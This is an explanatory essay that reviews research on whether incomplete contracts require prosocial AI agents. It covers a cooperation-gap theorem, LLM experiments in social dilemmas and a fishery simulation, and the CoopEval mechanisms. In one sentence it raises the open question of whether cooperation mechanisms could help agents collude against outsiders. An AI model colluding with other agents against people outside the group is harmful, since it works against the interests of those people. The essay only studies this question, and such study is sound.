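A mechanism is a set of rules that changes what agents can do or what they gain from it, for instance through fines, bonuses or bans. Economists design mechanisms so that even selfish agents produce a good result for the group. One example is the fines in the simulated two-firm market, which worked partly because the monitor had a complete record of each firm's output.

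A contract is incomplete if it has to treat situations that call for different actions the same way. Suppose the agents of two firms develop software together. Some projects need thorough testing and others need quick delivery. Both agents can tell which kind of project they have, but they can't prove it to an outsider. The contract can therefore only require thorough testing in all projects or in none, and either rule will be wrong for some of them.

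Huang and colleagues describe this by sorting all possible states of the world into groups. A rule can depend on which group the true state belongs to, but not on the state itself. They call a group "incontractible" if no single combination of actions is best in every state it contains. The two kinds of project form such a group. Contracts can also be incomplete because detailed clauses cost too much to write or enforce, because some situations are too complex to describe, or because the parties may prefer to stay vague.

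The cooperation gap measures the resulting loss. Let W\*(ω) be the highest total payoff the agents could reach in state ω, and let W(M, ω) be the total in the best Nash equilibrium for selfish agents under mechanism M. The gap is the average difference over all states:

Δ(M) = E[W\*(ω) − W(M, ω)].

Using the best equilibrium is generous to the rules, because the agents may end up in a worse one.

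### Two firms and hidden effort

Suppose the contract stops either firm from abandoning the project, but nobody can prove how hard each firm's agent works. The table shows one firm's payoff.

| | The other works hard | The other idles |
|---|---|---|
| Works hard | 4 | 1 |
| Idles | 5 | 2 |

A selfish agent idles whatever the other does, because idling earns it 5 instead of 4 if the other works, and 2 instead of 1 if the other idles. Both therefore idle and earn a total of 4 instead of 8. A fine for idling would not help if nobody can prove who idled, so the cooperation gap is 4.

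A prosocial agent maximises

own payoff + λ × total payoff,

where λ measures how much it cares about the total. If the other agent works hard, working hard is worth 4 + 8λ and idling is worth 5 + 6λ. If the other idles, the values are 1 + 6λ and 2 + 4λ. In both cases, working hard is better once λ exceeds 1/2. This doesn't require much generosity. The total includes the agent's own payoff, so at λ = 1/2 the agent still gives its own payoff three times as much weight as the other's.

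Now suppose effort can be proved in three quarters of projects. In those projects, a fine of 2 for idling makes hard work the better choice, and the gap disappears. The gap remains 4 in the other quarter, so the average gap is 1.

### The theorem and its assumption

Theorem 6 in the paper states that the cooperation gap is above zero for every mechanism the designer could use, provided that a condition called strict incontractibility holds. The condition is that, under every such mechanism, there are some states in which none of the best combinations of actions is a Nash equilibrium for selfish agents. These states must have a positive probability. The proof has four steps:

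1. Choose any mechanism. By assumption, there is a set of states with positive probability in which no best combination of actions is an equilibrium.
2. In those states, even the best equilibrium gives a total below the maximum.
3. In all other states, the total in equilibrium can equal the maximum but never exceed it.
4. The loss is therefore never negative and sometimes positive, so its average is positive.

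The proof is correct, but it assumes most of its conclusion. If the best outcome is not an equilibrium in some states, it follows directly that selfish agents fall short of it in those states. The proof doesn't use the groups of states that rules can't distinguish.

The condition can also fail in an incontractible group. If the two software firms split all profits and costs equally, both agents will want to test exactly when testing is profitable, even though the contract can't specify when that is. The dispute is therefore about how often the condition holds, which the theorem doesn't show.

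Huang and colleagues also claim that one minimum loss applies to all mechanisms. Let γ be the smallest loss from any combination of actions that isn't best, and let p be the probability of the least likely state. Then

Δ(M) ≥ pγ.

In the example where effort can be proved in three quarters of projects, p is 1/4. The total falls from 8 to 6 if one agent idles, so γ is 2. The minimum gap is therefore 0.5, while the actual gap is 1.

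The appendix supports a single minimum, since neither p nor γ depends on the mechanism. However, the argument works only if the number of states is finite and agents don't randomise. If agents could randomise, one mechanism might get them to work hard 99 per cent of the time, another 99.9 per cent, and so on, and the argument would no longer give a minimum above zero. The minimum can also be tiny, such as a thousandth of γ when there are a thousand equally likely states.

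*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* states in its May abstract that "no realistic mechanism" can eliminate the loss, and in its conference listing that "no common mechanism" can. Both claims are about the mechanisms people actually use, so they need evidence beyond the proof.

### Ways around hidden effort

Huang and colleagues accept that their result doesn't apply if contracts can cover everything relevant, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. The second exception can apply even when nobody can prove who idled, as long as the overall result of the project is public. The contract could then fine each firm 2 whenever the result is worse than two hard-working agents would achieve. An agent that idles alone would earn 3 instead of 4, so both working hard is an equilibrium.

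A weakness of this collective fine is that both agents idling is also an equilibrium, because an agent that works alone would earn −1 instead of 0. The fine also doesn't work if the firms can't pay at least 1 or if nobody can verify the result. The appendix proves that the theorem's condition holds in strict dilemmas when defection leaves no evidence or when the temptation to defect exceeds the largest possible penalty.

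Repeated dealings can also give selfish agents a reason to work hard. In the example, each firm can infer the other's effort from its own payoff, even if it can't prove anything to a court. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of another project after each one, and each agent stops working hard for good once the other idles. An agent that keeps working hard can expect to earn 4 / 0.2 = 20. An agent that idles now can expect 5 + 0.8 × 2 / 0.2 = 13. Selfish agents can sustain hard work this way as long as the chance of another project is at least one third, which rules out strangers that meet only once.

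The economists Maskin and Tirole raised a more general objection, that a contract can sometimes refer to payoffs when nobody can describe the events themselves. Huang and colleagues reply that this requires strong assumptions that other economists have disputed, such as a binding commitment never to renegotiate.

Prosocial agents can't always make up for an incomplete contract either. Another theorem in the paper shows when they can, but it assumes that they know which actions are best. If the contract can't specify which projects need testing and the agents don't know, good intentions won't help. The agents can therefore make up for the contract only if they know something that it can't take into account.

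Huang and colleagues also mention earlier research in which altruism worsened outcomes in some congestion games, where agents choose between shared routes and the best choice depends on what the others do. The paper leaves these games out because no action in them is always the cooperative one.

The condition may still hold often, since care and honesty are hard to prove in many kinds of work. But the paper doesn't estimate how often it holds among deployed agents.

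### Selfish and prosocial instructions in two-player games

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4o, Grok-4.1-Fast and Gemma 4 31B in two kinds of experiment. In both, they made agents selfish by prompting them to maximise their own payoff, or prosocial by prompting them to maximise the group's total. The prosocial instruction gave no extra weight to the agent's own payoff, so it corresponds to an infinitely large λ.

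The prosocial behaviour in these experiments came from a system prompt, as a later study, *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), points out. The models' training was unchanged, so the experiments don't test the earlier paper's conclusion that developers should make agents intrinsically prosocial.

The first experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always earns a player a higher payoff, and the stag hunt, in which cooperating is the better choice if the other player also cooperates. The games came with stories about AI risks, such as two companies deciding whether to enforce safeguards. In the main version, each agent also chose between high and low effort. The agents had either no contract, a written agreement without enforcement, or a contract enforced by a program. The program could fine agents, transfer payoffs or change an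 agent's action, but its rules could not depend on effort.

The table shows how often the two agents reached the highest possible total, averaged over the five models. The middle column appears to cover agents with neither instruction.

| Game and contract | Selfish | Neither instruction | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, none | 0% | 9% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, written | 10% | 89% | 100% |
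| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced | 39% | 87% | 100% |
| Stag hunt, none | 15% | 28% | 100% |
| Stag hunt, written | 17% | 94% | 100% |
| Stag hunt, enforced | 32% | 82% | 98% |

Selfish agents with enforced contracts missed the best outcome in more than 60 per cent of games. In the version without effort levels, the shortfall was only 16 percentage points and not statistically significant. This fits the argument that contracts work worse when something important is hidden. The prosocial results are less surprising because those agents could see the payoffs and only had to find the highest total.

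The shortfall is much larger than the theory predicts. The table counts every game that misses the exact best outcome as a failure, even if it comes close. Once a contract enforces cooperation, the best equilibrium for selfish agents is for one to make a high effort and the other a low one. By the paper's payoff formulas, this equilibrium captures about 96 per cent of the gain from moving from mutual defection to the best outcome. Most of the measured shortfall comes from selfish agents missing good outcomes that the contracts made possible.

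The results in the middle column also weaken the case for prosocial instructions. With an unenforced written agreement, agents given neither instruction reached the best outcome in 89 and 94 per cent of games, even though the agreement could not mention effort. Grok was an exception in the prisoner's dilemma, at 59 per cent. The agents may have succeeded partly because they were obedient, since the sample prompt tells them to honour their commitment.

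Huang and colleagues estimated λ from games without effort levels, contracts or prosocial instructions. The estimate was at least 4.1 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, and between 0 and 0.11 for the other four. They infer that these four would need an explicit prosocial intervention to close the gap. But their table suggests that an agreement may often be enough, as long as nobody tells the agents to be selfish.

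### The same instructions in a fishery

The second experiment extended GovSim, with five agents fishing from one lake for up to 12 months. Huang and colleagues varied the number of prosocial agents from zero to five and ran 900 simulations. The fish stock doubled every month in one version and grew unpredictably in the other. Agents could negotiate a new contract each month, and three of the five had to approve it.

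Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and kept the lake productive for 4.2 months longer. The highest sustainable catch is 600 tons when the fish population grows predictably, according to the paper. Written agreements added only about 30 tons. Enforced contracts reduced the catch by about 28 tons when growth was predictable and had no clear effect when it wasn't.

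The enforced contracts did badly because the agents wrote them badly, often setting limits far too low and renegotiating in only 12 per cent of the rounds in which the contract was wasteful. With predictable growth, a limit of 10 tons per agent per month would have been close to ideal, and the agents could have written it. The contracts' failure is therefore not evidence that such a rule is impossible.

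The benefit of prosociality was also no larger when growth was unpredictable, at about 109 tons. The fishery results show that prosocial instructions help, but not that they do so by making up for incomplete contracts. Prosocial agents also sometimes did badly under a bad contract. In one set of five runs with prosocial GPT-4o agents and enforced contracts, the lake survived every time, but in three runs each agent caught only about one fish.

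Agents also respond to the expectation of enforcement. In a smaller test with Grok, Huang and colleagues kept the contract the same and changed only whether the agents believed it would be enforced. Belief in enforcement reduced violations from 27 to 4 per cent in the two-player games and from 85 to 51 per cent in an all-selfish fishery. The test covered only one model, but the differences are large.

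### Prosocial agents among selfish ones

Prosocial agents are easy to exploit if they can't recognise selfish ones. In the worked example, a prosocial agent with λ above 1/2 works hard even if the other agent idles. When that happens, its owner earns 1 and the other owner earns 5. Their total of 6 is higher than the total of 4 from two selfish agents, but the prosocial agent's owner would have earned 2 with a selfish agent. If the other agent is prosocial, an owner earns 5 with a selfish agent and 4 with a prosocial one. Each owner therefore does better with a selfish agent whatever the other owner chooses, so the owners face the same dilemma as the agents did.

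Huang and colleagues prove that, in strict dilemmas, every agent earns more if all cooperate than if all defect. But one owner can't make the others choose prosocial agents, so this result doesn't solve the owners' problem. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single defecting agent can cause a collapse and gain more than the others.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in larger groups. Three models wrote strategies for social dilemmas under a "Collective" or a "Selfish" prompt. Welfare fell as the share of selfish strategies grew. When strategies could spread through cultural evolution, larger groups ended up with mostly selfish strategies and low welfare.

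Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect each other's code for prosociality before working together. But an owner could show one prompt and run the agent on another, and trained values are even harder to check. Someone would also have to run the inspections and exclude agents that fail. Prosocial agents would therefore still depend on an enforced rule, so they complement structural safeguards rather than replace them.

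Agents can also protect themselves by changing which other agents they are connected to. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* describes an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which cooperation rose from 0.19 to 0.85 when agents could cut their links to defectors. Cutting links makes defection less attractive without changing the agents' values.

Altruism can harm a group even when no member is selfish. In a fishing simulation from *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved. Smaller models that had more time to adapt often survived longer if they started out selfish.

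### Cooperation without shared values

Tewolde takes the opposite approach in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, an article published by the Cooperative AI Foundation. He argues that designers should change the interaction so that cooperation is in each agent's own interest, because an open platform can't assume that every agent has the same moral instructions or that such instructions will survive pressure to earn more.

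He developed *CoopEval* with colleagues to compare four ways of doing this:

- With repetition, the same agents meet again and can respond to each other's earlier choices.
- With reputation, agents meet new partners and see what those partners did before.
- With mediation, agents can let a third party choose for them, according to a plan that it has published in advance.
- With contracting, agents agree on payments that depend on everyone's actions.

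Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played four social dilemmas with instructions to maximise their own points. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a calculation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
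| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including former partners' histories | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracting | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The *CoopEval* results are good evidence that rules can produce cooperation among agents with selfish instructions. They count against any general claim that agents must be prosocial to cooperate, but they don't contradict the theorem by Huang and colleagues, because the contracts in *CoopEval* could depend on every action and no effort was hidden. Whether agents need to be prosocial seems to depend on how much of the relevant behaviour the rules can cover.

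In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation, but they performed very differently. Repetition and reputation can support it only if further interactions are likely enough. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so agents still have to recognise the better outcome and expect the others to choose it. With reputation, agents often mentioned in their reasoning that they were unsure what others would do, and longer histories seemed to make things worse.

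Tewolde warns that the results apply to particular versions of each mechanism in simple games. It remains open whether stronger agents could exploit weaker ones, or whether the same mechanisms would help agents collude against outsiders.

Results differed widely between models. With contracting, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 and GPT-4o scored 0.45. Scores above 1 are possible because contracts can move payoffs from one player to another. A high average therefore doesn't mean everyone benefited equally.

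Scores were nearly perfect after selection, but selection can reduce the number of models as well as the amount of defection. In one game with contracts, three of the six models were eventually outcompeted. If the models represented different developers, cooperation would have become more reliable while the number of independent developers fell.

### When all agents want the same thing

Huang and colleagues measure welfare, which is the sum of the agents' payoffs. A group can have high welfare and little pluralism.

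Agents that all maximise the same total no longer have different aims. Suppose three colleagues' assistants choose between two meeting schedules. The first is worth 10 to two of the colleagues and −15 to the third, for a total of 5. The second is worth 1 to each, for a total of 3. If all three assistants maximise the total, they will all choose the first schedule, including the third colleague's own, so no assistant represents that colleague's interests.

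Huang and colleagues acknowledge that maximising a total can be unfair, but in their experiments the outcome with the highest total was also fair and the best for each individual. The results therefore don't show how prosocial agents would treat a principal whose interests conflict with maximising the total.

The outcome also depends on whose payoffs count. If the two firms in the simulated market maximised their joint profit, they would restrict output like a monopoly, because joint profit leaves out their customers' interests. The firms would be prosocial towards each other but harm their customers. Whoever defines the group and decides how to compare its members' interests therefore has considerable control over all the agents. If one developer trained its own definition into a widely used model, control could become more concentrated even if every agent behaved as intended.

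Moderate prosociality would reduce this problem. In the worked example, both agents work hard if λ exceeds 1/2. In the meeting example, the third colleague's assistant would still object to the first schedule unless its λ exceeded 8. An agent can therefore care enough about others to do its share of the work and still stand up for its principal. Huang and colleagues told agents to maximise only their own payoff or only the total, or gave them neither instruction. They never told agents to balance the two, so their experiments provide little evidence of how well agents that do would cooperate.

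Rules such as those in *CoopEval* let agents cooperate while keeping their own aims, but they can also concentrate control. With mediation, one third party chooses for every agent that delegates to it, though its plan is public and agents can decline. With contracting, agents vote on several proposals, and the author of the winning proposal shapes the terms for everyone who accepts it.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that cooperation is the process through which a society selects good equilibria and avoids harmful ones, not a trait of individual agents. In the paper's hypothetical example, competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Every system does what its designers asked, but tables stay empty while hundreds of people can't get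 one.

If the agents in that example shared a concern for all diners, they would have less reason to make phantom bookings. They would still have to choose among many ways to share the tables, and people might reasonably disagree about which is best. Trivedi and colleagues want designers to preserve human agency as part of the system's structure. For the colleague who loses out in the meeting example, this could mean a right to veto or appeal the schedule, even if all three assistants approve it.
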